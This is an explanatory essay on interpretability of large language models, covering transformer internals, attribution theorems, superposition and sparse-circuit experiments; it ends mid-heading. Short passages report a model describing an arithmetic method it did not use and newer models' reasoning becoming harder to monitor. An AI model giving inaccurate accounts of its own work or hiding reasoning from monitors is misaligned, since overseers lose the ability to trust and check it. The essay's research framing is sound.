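# Interpretability as a design goal for large AI models: what can and cannot be explained after training

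## What it means to explain a language model

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers in the model until it predicts text well. The probabilities come from these numbers, not from rules a programmer wrote. Developers can run, copy and measure the model, but they mostly cannot say how it reaches a given answer. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how it does.

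In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model with about 600 billion adjustable numbers, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call a fluent, confident statement that is false or unsupported a hallucination. Explaining such an error means answering "Why did it say that?", but this question has more than one meaning, and telling the meanings apart takes some knowledge of what happens between the prompt and the answer.

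### From prompt to next token

DeepSeek-V3, like nearly every current language model, is a transformer, a type of neural network. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. That list is the starting point of what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each token position. The running list is hundreds of numbers long in a small model and up to tens of thousands long in a large one.

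The stream then passes through a stack of layers. (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 96.) Each layer adds to the stream twice.

Attention comes first and moves information between positions. An attention step has several "heads" that run in parallel. Each head scores how relevant every position so far is to the current one, converts the scores into shares that sum to one, and copies in a mixture of their information in those proportions. At the end of the birthday question, for instance, a head might copy information from the position of the surname.

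The neurons are in the next step, the feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the stream by its own set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The resulting number, called the neuron's activation, sets how strongly the neuron adds its own fixed pattern of numbers back into the stream.

In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the stream $h$ after layer $\ell$ is

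$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

where MHA marks the contribution of attention and FFN that of the feed-forward step. The stream is also the only channel through which parts of the model in different layers affect one another, a point that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) puts as a formal proposition.

After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software then picks the most likely token or, as *Failure by Interference* (2025) notes, draws one at random according to those probabilities. Random drawing is probably why DeepSeek-V3 produced three different dates, since the model had spread its probability over many dates.

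Elhage and colleagues show what a transformer's layers contribute by considering a model with none. Such a model predicts the next token from the current one alone, so it can learn little beyond which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Connecting a date to a name several words earlier requires layers.

The difference between a model's weights and its activations matters throughout interpretability. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the numbers the model computes afresh for each input.

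### Why developers can see every number and still lack an explanation

Training starts from random weights. For each stretch of text, the training procedure checks how much probability the model gave to the token that came next and calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have raised that probability. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that helps, a method called gradient descent. Later stages, which turn the text predictor into an assistant, use other targets but the same kind of adjustment.

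Nobody assigns a function to individual weights in a language model. Training adjusts the weights to reduce error, and an arrangement that a person could understand has no advantage over one that nobody could. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies the company's models learn "arrive inscrutable to us". OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) similarly says, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge."

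This ignorance is odd because a developer can print every weight in the model and every activation on the birthday prompt. Suppose the printout shows that a neuron in the thirtieth layer took the value 2.7. That is an exact fact about the computation, but it doesn't indicate whether the neuron has to do with surnames, summer months or the word "if". Elhage and colleagues compare the task to recovering readable source code from a program's machine code. Interpreting a trained network may be harder, because it never had source code, as a conventional program usually did.

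The model is also harder to explain because its parts share the residual stream. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by the midpoint of a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have added to the stream as it has dimensions, so a single dimension holds the sum of many contributions.

According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. By that standard, a diagram that satisfies curiosity but doesn't help people do any of these things is not yet an explanation.

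### Three meanings of "why"

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods for explaining a model's output by whether they trace it to the input, the parts of the model, or the training data. The question "Why did the model say 3 July?" has a different meaning for each type of method.

An investigator can test which parts of the prompt mattered by changing them and seeing whether the answer changes. For example, they could delete the instruction to answer only if the model knows, or replace Kalai's name with a film star's or an invented one. If the model gives dates just as often without the instruction, the instruction had little influence. Removing one item at a time misses cases where two items matter only together. Shapley values, a tool from game theory, account for such cases by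 measuring what each item adds to every possible combination of the others. But the number of combinations doubles with each token, and a prompt of twenty tokens has more than a million. In practice, researchers approximate the values, and different approximations can give conflicting accounts of the same answer.

**What computation ran inside?** An investigator can switch off an attention head or a neuron, or alter its activation, and see whether the date changes. This might reveal something like what Anthropic found in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has a built-in tendency to decline questions that a familiar name suppresses. If the model recognizes a name but lacks the facts about the person, this tendency can be suppressed by mistake, so the model answers when it should decline. Kalai is a published researcher whose name the model may recognize, so this explanation fits the birthday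 case well. But the finding is about a different company's model, and DeepSeek-V3 may work differently.

**What in training produced that computation?** The direct test is to remove a document from the training data, retrain the model and compare the answers. Retraining a model of this size even once costs far too much, let alone once for each document, so researchers estimate the effect from gradients. Kalai and colleagues instead make a general argument about training: some facts appear too rarely in the data for a model to learn them, and the usual tests give credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know". They assume nothing about the transformer, so their argument could be right without showing which neurons produced "3 July".

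Zhang and colleagues stress how much the methods have in common, since all of them perturb something, follow gradients or fit a simple approximation. The techniques are similar, but the differences matter more to someone who has to repair a failure. Knowing which words in the prompt mattered helps a user rephrase the question. Knowing the internal computation might let a developer detect the failure as it happens, while an explanation based on training is the one relevant to the next model.

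### Plausible and faithful explanations

Asking a model for its reasons is the easiest way to explain an answer, but the reasons it gives may not describe how it computed that answer. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit exactly. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in schools, with a carried 1, which it had not used.

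An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to its reader, and faithful if it describes the computation that produced the output. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace this distinction to a debate over attention. Early researchers mapped which words each attention head weighted most. Many treated these maps as explanations because the heavily weighted words were often the ones a human reader would pick. That made the maps plausible, but nobody had established that they were faithful. In 2019 Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could lead to the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith found that removing the most heavily weighted words often changed little.

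How faithful an explanation is doesn't depend on how plausible it seems. The two-path account of 36 + 59 is the more faithful one, though most people would not have guessed it. Testing for faithfulness therefore means intervening on the model. If an explanation names certain parts of the model as important, switching them off should damage the result, and switching off the rest should not. Kadem and Zheng point out that this test can miss important parts when two of them do the same job. Removing either one has almost no effect, so both look unimportant unless they are removed together.

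Recent tools make the distinction more pressing because their output is so easy to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one language model to turn activations into English and a second to rebuild the activations from the English (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The sentences became more informative during training. Because the training rewarded only successful rebuilding, with no explicit incentive for faithfulness, the team checked its case studies against independent methods.

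### Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

The neuron is the natural place to start looking for meaning, but early results were discouraging. In one image-recognition network, a single neuron responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several things with no apparent connection. If most neurons are like this, we can learn very little about what the model was computing from a list of the neurons active on the birthday prompt.

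The leading explanation for why one neuron can respond to both cats and cars has been superposition. This is the hypothesis that a network stores more features (patterns that stand for something a person can name) than it has dimensions, by letting the features overlap. The overlap is tolerable if each feature is rarely active, because two features that share space will then seldom be active at once. On this view, the meaningful units are combinations spread across many neurons, and the cat-and-car neuron has no meaning of its own.

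Researchers look for those combinations by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. The autoencoder rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few entries from a very long list, and researchers hope that each entry will match one feature. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues made an early case for the method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The rewriting is approximate, and whatever it leaves out remains unexplained.

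Nick Cammarata, who helped find the original evidence for superposition, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field misread that evidence and that most neurons in current models have one main function.

### Explain the model later, or build it to be readable

All the methods so far are post-hoc, meaning they apply a separate procedure to a model that its developers trained without considering whether it could be explained. The alternative is built-in interpretability, which constrains the model's structure or training in a way meant to make its computation readable. A decision tree is the classic example, because the series of tests that produces its answer also explains it. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts a method as built-in if the model has to compute its output through the readable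 parts, so that changing them directly changes the output. For the birthday question, a post-hoc study would take DeepSeek-V3 as it is and look for what distinguishes a remembered date from a guess. A built-in design might instead pass every date through a unit trained to indicate whether the model has learned it.

Those who favour explaining models after training argue that such constraints weaken them, because gradient descent finds better solutions when it can use any arrangement of weights. Until recently, the models that people could read were too weak for serious language tasks. Sharkey and colleagues report that many attempts to train for readable activations have not been competitive, and that superposition tended to return anyway. OpenAI's researchers, who are themselves trying to build readable models, grant that dense networks, in which nearly every weight is nonzero, are fundamentally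 more efficient to deploy. Supporters of explaining models afterwards therefore want to train the most capable model possible and get better at looking inside it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the goal in an April 2025 essay as something like an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's workings.

The opposing side answers that an explanation added later is separate from the model and may not match it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known version of this argument in 2019, about high-stakes decisions. Gao and colleagues extend it to language models. They argue that simplified stand-ins for the model, probes that pick up only correlations, and sparse autoencoders, which leave some error, all approximate the model's computation. They consider direct intervention on the model's parts more trustworthy, but say its results are so fine-grained that they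 rarely explain the model as a whole.

Much of this disagreement is empirical. It concerns how much capability a readable design gives up at the scale of today's leading models, and how much of an ordinary model post-hoc methods can faithfully recover. Gao and colleagues believe the old trade-off between readability and capability is weakening and that readable designs can stay competitive at scale. Their survey gives reasons for caution, since it describes one promising design that researchers have tried only on relatively small models and another that often falls behind standard networks as size grows. If Cammarata's claim holds up, a dense network with mostly readable neurons would offer much of what the builders want without the design constraint.

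### Who can look inside

Someone who uses a model through an app sees only text. They can vary the prompt to learn which words matter, but they cannot switch off a neuron. Published weights, such as DeepSeek-V3's, let anyone with the necessary hardware study the internal computation as well. The weights do not include the training data, so mostly only the developer can investigate what in training caused an error. Having both the weights and the data lets the developer look for an explanation but does not provide one.

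Many models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. For a while this text seemed to help explain how they reached their answers, but it is becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing main aim of understanding networks completely. It now gives priority to checking activations for signs of trouble that the text leaves out, and to tracing the causes of particular failures.

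## What theory says about the limits of explanation

Researchers have proved several results that limit how trained networks can be explained, but none shows that explanation is impossible. Each depends on assumptions, and most rule out only a particular kind of explanation, such as one that is complete, uniquely correct, or easy to compute. The best-known argument is not a theorem, and it concerns software for courts and hospitals more than language models.

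### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019) defines a black box as a function that is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret. An explanation, in Rudin's usage, is a second model that reproduces most of what the black box does. If it matched the black box everywhere, people could use it instead. Otherwise, the explanation is sometimes wrong (in one case out of ten if it agrees with the black box 90% of the time), and its readers can't tell when.

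Even if a simple model matched a complex one's outputs perfectly, it might not show how the complex one produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model that used race as an input to COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a simple model that uses race can imitate a tool that does not.

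This is a good argument against explanations that stand in for the model. It has less force against an account of one part of a network, such as Anthropic's finding that a familiar name suppresses Claude's tendency to decline a question. That finding isn't meant to replace Claude, and researchers can test it by intervening on the network. Rudin's reasoning rules out an account that is complete, exact and much simpler than the model, unless, as she allows, the model was interpretable all along.

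Her alternative is to use a readable model from the start. An algorithm called CORELS produced this one from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

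The three-rule model and COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, have similar rates of true and false alarms on the Florida data. Rudin also points out that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't show that three rules can match a neural network. For that comparison, Rudin relies on other studies, in which standard machine-learning methods and readable ones predicted re-arrest about equally well.

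Rudin explains why such a short list can do so well using the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy comes within a chosen margin of the best. Finite data can't single out one model, so the set may be large, and its members may make different predictions. Rudin argues that a large and varied set probably includes functions that a simpler function can approximate well, in which case it also includes a simple model. This argument gives a reason to expect accurate simple models but doesn't prove that they exist.

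The argument is strong for tables of data. Each column already means something to a person, and very different algorithms often reach nearly the same accuracy, as one would expect if the Rashomon set were large. Rudin contrasts this with images and speech, where the model receives pixels and sound files and the choice of algorithm does affect performance. She gives one encouraging example from vision, a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored parts of training photographs. It is about as accurate as the ordinary network it is based on. But the comparison happens in a layer at the end of a deep network, and the earlier layers are no easier to interpret than those of the ordinary network.

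Text is more like pixels than like a table. The effect of the word "not" depends on the other words in the sentence, and the classic readable models can't express that because they add up a separate contribution from each input. Rudin also concedes that optimization may struggle to find an interpretable model even where one exists. A readable model that predicts text as well as DeepSeek-V3 may exist, but the Rashomon argument doesn't show that it does or how to train it.

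A large Rashomon set helps people choose a model but makes it harder to say which inputs matter. Suppose two columns of a table rise and fall together, and two models are equally accurate, one relying on the first column and the other on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can then be faithful, stable and complete all at once. A faithful ranking has to reverse when we switch models, a stable one must stay the same, and a complete one must rank one column above the other. This is a serious obstacle to general claims about which column matters, but much less of one for a developer explaining a single finished model, who can give up stability because nobody is using the other models.

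### What attribution scores leave open

Explaining one fixed model has its own difficulty, which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) set out in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline:

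$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$, $f(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$, and the baseline $\mu$ is a reference input or a collection of them. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties. SHAP is based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

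People use these scores to answer questions like "Would the output go up if I raised this number a little?" The scores can fail at this even when a model has only one input. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. The model $f(t) = t$ gets a score of $f(1) - f(0) = 1$, and so does $g(t) = 3t - 2t^2$. At $t = 1$, however, $f$ has a slope of 1 and $g$ has a slope of −1. A loan applicant who saw the score and raised the input slightly would therefore raise the output under $f$ but lower it under $g$.

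Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this holds generally. For any behaviour near the input and any score, a rich enough class of models contains one that has both. This is possible because the score depends partly on the model's behaviour far from the input, near the baseline, which can vary freely. The proof assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood of the input and that the class includes piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

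The authors conclude that these methods can be no better than random guessing, and they give the phrase a precise meaning. Someone has to decide between two hypotheses about the model, say "rising" and "falling", from the score alone. Specificity is the probability of accepting "rising" when it is true, and sensitivity the probability of rejecting it when "falling" is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem is

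$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Flipping a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5. Always answering "falling" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No way of reading the scores can guarantee a better trade-off. A method could still do well on the networks that training tends to produce, because this result only limits what can be guaranteed.

The paper therefore also reports experiments on ten networks for each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of them. Plain gradients and two other methods that use only the network's behavior near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. None of the networks was a language model, and the theorem fits language models imperfectly because it assumes inputs that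 vary continuously or at least take more than a few values. When an investigator tests a language model by keeping or deleting a word, that input has only two values.

Some cases escape the theorem. Most attribution methods are right about linear models. For a small enough change, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. It is also always possible to query the model many times. If the output can't change faster than some known rate $L$, then $n$ random queries within a distance $\delta$ detect a change of size $\varepsilon$ with a sensitivity of

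$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and no false alarms. With the authors' example values (a 1% change in the output, a 5% change in the input and $L = 1$), five queries are enough to pass 90% sensitivity for one feature. For ten features together, the authors need about 20,000, because the cost grows exponentially with the number of features.

Explanation is still possible under the theorem, but no single set of easily computed scores can answer every question about a model. Bilodeau and colleagues advise choosing the question first and then testing the model directly to answer it. That seems right for a user who wants to know what would change an answer, but it is less useful to a researcher who wants to know how the model computed it, because repeated queries reveal only behaviour.

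### Many circuits for one behaviour

Researchers who study the computation itself often look for a circuit, a set of units and connections that carries out a particular task. A model may have more than one circuit for the same task. Suppose two neurons each detect Kalai's surname, and either is enough to make the model produce a date. A circuit that runs through either neuron then reproduces the model's answers.

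Maxime Méloux and coauthors showed in 2025 that more than one explanation can fit the same network. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. When they started from algorithms instead, more than one algorithm matched the same network perfectly, and one algorithm could match several different parts of it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) takes this work further. Large models have a similar problem. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), analysts can arrive at different circuits for the same behaviour of a language model, depending on their method.

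How much non-uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for. If two circuits predict the same result for every intervention a developer cares about, the developer can use either. If their predictions differ for some intervention, performing it will rule out at least one of them. Non-uniqueness is a bigger problem for repairs, because removing one surname neuron leaves the other working. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and explicit rival hypotheses, partly because common methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. This is a sensible response to non-uniqueness, because it doesn't assume there is a single correct explanation but still allows that some explanations are wrong.

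Another response is to prefer the smallest circuit that performs the task. This narrows the choice, but finding the smallest circuit is very hard. A network with only 300 units has $2^{300}$ subsets of units, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is too many to try. A clever algorithm might avoid most of that search, but there are proven limits on how much algorithms can help. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, proved that understanding circuits remains computationally hard even after many other obstacles are removed, and that accepting an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examined current search methods, which are shortcuts that may not scale or give faithful results.

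This kind of hardness normally means that no efficient method works for every network, assuming that P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe. Some networks may still be easy cases. Finding the best short rule list is also hard in the worst case. Rudin writes that trying every list could take until the end of the universe, yet CORELS found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute. The proofs don't establish whether trained language models are similarly easy cases.

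The complexity results still allow researchers to use a circuit that is larger than necessary and to test its faithfulness by intervening on the model. But they suggest that guaranteed minimal circuits will be hard to find, and that faster computers alone won't solve the problem.

### When any algorithm fits any network

A researcher can guess an algorithm and test whether the network implements it, instead of searching for a circuit. This framework is called causal abstraction. Sutter and colleagues use a task in which a sentence names two people, say Juana and Kristi, and then Kristi gives something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". Their candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the sentence named the giver first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

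To test the algorithm, the researcher needs an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. The researcher runs the network on two sentences and copies the part of the activations that supposedly holds the variable from one run into the other. If the algorithm is right, the answer should switch to the other name whenever the copied value differs from the original. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the network gives the predicted answer. A score of 100% looks like excellent evidence because it comes from intervening on the network rather than from correlation alone.

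Sutter and colleagues prove that it can be worth nothing. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between essentially any network and any algorithm for the same task. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
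4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Intuitively, if the activations still contain the whole input, a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's variable itself, then produce activations that make the network give the required answer. The network then appears to implement the algorithm, although the map did the computation. In practice, maps with eight layers reached nearly perfect scores throughout the training of a model with 410 million weights, including the first 3,000 or so steps, before the model began to learn the task.

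The proof rules out a good score from an unrestricted map as evidence. One of at least two ways to make the test harder is to try the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained their map on some names and tested it on others, it failed, as one would expect if it had memorized its examples. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will generalize.

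The other is to restrict the map to linear functions, which can rotate the activations but not compute much with them. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress, as one would want from a test. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, which sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. There is also evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map could miss those. The explanation therefore depends on an assumption about how networks store information, which the test can't confirm.

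### Five features in two dimensions

Researchers usually believe that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that a network represents several active features by adding their directions. If the directions are perpendicular, a linear map can read each feature without interference from the others. But a space has only as many perpendicular directions as dimensions, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that beyond that number superposition, in which feature directions overlap, is unavoidable. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a model small enough to show exactly what interference this overlap causes.

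The model squeezes a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ contains a trainable constant for each feature. With five features and two dimensions, what the model learns depends on how often the features are active. If they are active most of the time, the model represents only the two most important, each in its own dimension. If each is absent 90% of the time, the model represents all five, and their directions form a pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart.

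The model reads a feature by taking the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction. If all directions have length 1, the dot product of two neighbouring directions is cos 72°, about 0.31, and that of two directions two corners apart is cos 144°, about −0.81. The table gives the readings before ReLU, with $b = 0$.

| Fully active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
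|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When feature 1 is active alone, ReLU turns the large negative readings into zeros. The two false readings of 0.31 remain, but a negative $b$ can remove them. Lengthening every direction to about 1.2 and subtracting 0.45 from each reading would make feature 1 read 1 and its neighbours 0, but a feature active at half strength would then read 0.28 instead of 0.5. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained models made a slight adjustment of this kind.

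The readings in the last row are much worse. Features 1 and 3 are fully active but have very low readings, while feature 2, which is absent, has the highest. No choice of $b$ can fix this, because features 1 and 3 together produce the same two numbers as feature 2 alone at 62% strength.

Such collisions are rarer when features are sparser. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 2.3% of inputs. If each is active 50% of the time, this happens on 81% of inputs. The trained model therefore uses the pentagon only when features are rarely active, because storing three more features is then worth an occasional bad error.

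Large models have far more room for features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.03, but these overlaps add up. With 100 features active at once, the combined interference with any one reading would typically be about 0.3, about the same as between neighbours in the pentagon. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the same trade-off in toy models, where packing in more features brings more interference.

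Even with superposition, the features may be recoverable. Elhage and colleagues point to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics which shows that one can often reconstruct a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much shorter list. This is the theoretical hope behind sparse autoencoders, and it depends on the features being sparse and on real networks resembling the toy model. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks, and in 2026 researchers still dispute whether superposition explains much about them.

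The collision between features 1 and 3 sets a firmer limit, since no method that uses only those two numbers can tell which features were in the input. The rest of the toy model also receives only those two numbers, and it responds as if feature 2 were present. Although an explanation that named feature 2 would be wrong about the input, it would accurately describe the model's computation, which is what someone looking for the cause of an error needs to know.

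## Experiments with networks whose connections are mostly zero

In the toy model with five features and two dimensions, features interfere because each one can spread over every dimension. Removing most connections should discourage this. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models in which nearly every weight is zero, then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple behaviours. Some of the circuits they found are small enough to draw in full, although later work has cast doubt on the method used to find them.

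### Training with one weight in a thousand

The models resemble GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and were trained on Python code written by larger OpenAI models. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers per token, which the team calls channels.

At the start of training, every weight can be nonzero. After each step of gradient descent, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks steadily over the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A weight that was set to zero can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough to be among those kept.

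A neuron in a dense model of this width reads from all 2,048 channels. In the sparse models it reads from only a few, so a model that spreads one concept over many channels uses up connections it needs elsewhere. Unlike the designer of a concept bottleneck, the researchers don't choose which concepts the model represents. They also mildly restrict activations, letting about one in four be nonzero.

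Sparser models predicted text less well but had smaller circuits. Widening a model while keeping its number of nonzero weights fixed improved text prediction and made the circuits smaller. The wider model has more possible positions for the same number of connections.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

Each of the 20 tasks makes the model choose between two continuations of some Python code. In one task, the model has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether `.add` or `+=` should come next.

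For each task, the team searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They describe this part as a set of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight that joins two nodes.

The search, called pruning, gives every node an on/off switch. Switching a node off freezes its activation at its average over the training text, so it no longer carries information about the prompt. The algorithm then uses gradient descent to adjust the switches so that few nodes stay on and the error on the task stays low. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Because the results depend heavily on the algorithm's settings, the team ran 256 searches for each pair of model and task.

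The researchers compared a sparse model with a dense one of similar pretraining loss, meaning the two predicted Python code about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. The researchers also ran the test in reverse by switching off only the circuit, and performance on the task fell sharply.

A small circuit may still be hard to understand. The team therefore chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day of researcher time on each, removing leftover nodes by hand and testing their descriptions of the circuits by intervening on the activations.

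### How a sparse model closes a quotation mark

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the code so far is `print("hello`. The model's vocabulary treats `("` as one token and `('` as another, and the circuit works as follows:

1. The opening token writes information about itself into the stream at its own position.
2. Two neurons in the first feed-forward step read this information. One is active for either kind of opening quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
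3. In a later layer, an attention head multiplies a number at the current position, called the query, by a number at each earlier position, called the key. The query is always about the same, and the key comes from the first neuron, so the head attends to the opening quote no matter what comes in between. It then copies a third number from that position, the value, which comes from the second neuron.
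4. A positive value makes a double closing quote more likely, and a negative one a single quote.

This explanation of the computation is far more complete than most accounts of language models. It lists every connection, and each can be checked. For instance, to test whether the query is constant, the researchers replaced it with a fixed number throughout the training text. The model's loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero.

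The two neurons, the key and query, and the value have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. The others presumably serve other behaviours. Some of the nodes keep the same meaning over all the training text, but others don't, so even here a complete explanation of how the circuit performs the task doesn't fully explain what its parts do.

### A failure predicted from the circuit

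The second circuit counts brackets. The model has to close a flat list with `]` and a list within a list with `]]`. Each opening bracket writes to three channels of the stream, and an attention head adds them into a single signal. The head's query is close to zero, so it attends to all positions equally and takes an average. With $b$ opening brackets among $n$ tokens, the result is proportional to

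$$\frac{b}{n}$$

A second head puts most of its attention on a fixed default unless this average is high enough. When it is, the head makes the model more likely to output `]]`.

The circuit's structure shows how to make it fail. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 80 tokens they give only 0.025, which is less than the 0.05 from a flat list with one bracket among 20. The model should therefore treat a long nested list as flat. Tests confirmed this, and the errors closely followed the strength of the averaged signal. The team also predicted the opposite error, and made the model close a flat list with `]]` by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it.

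These predictions are the best evidence in the paper. They concern how the whole model, not just the pruned circuit, behaves on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit, so they come close to the standard Sharkey and colleagues set for understanding a network. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. They may count brackets in the same way, though a different method could have the same weakness.

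The researchers simplified this circuit by removing 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that seemed redundant and rescaling two signals to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition but think the redundancy was harmless here. The six remaining channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without already knowing the task. They only partly explain their third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and fetch the type.

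### Why sparse models cost so much

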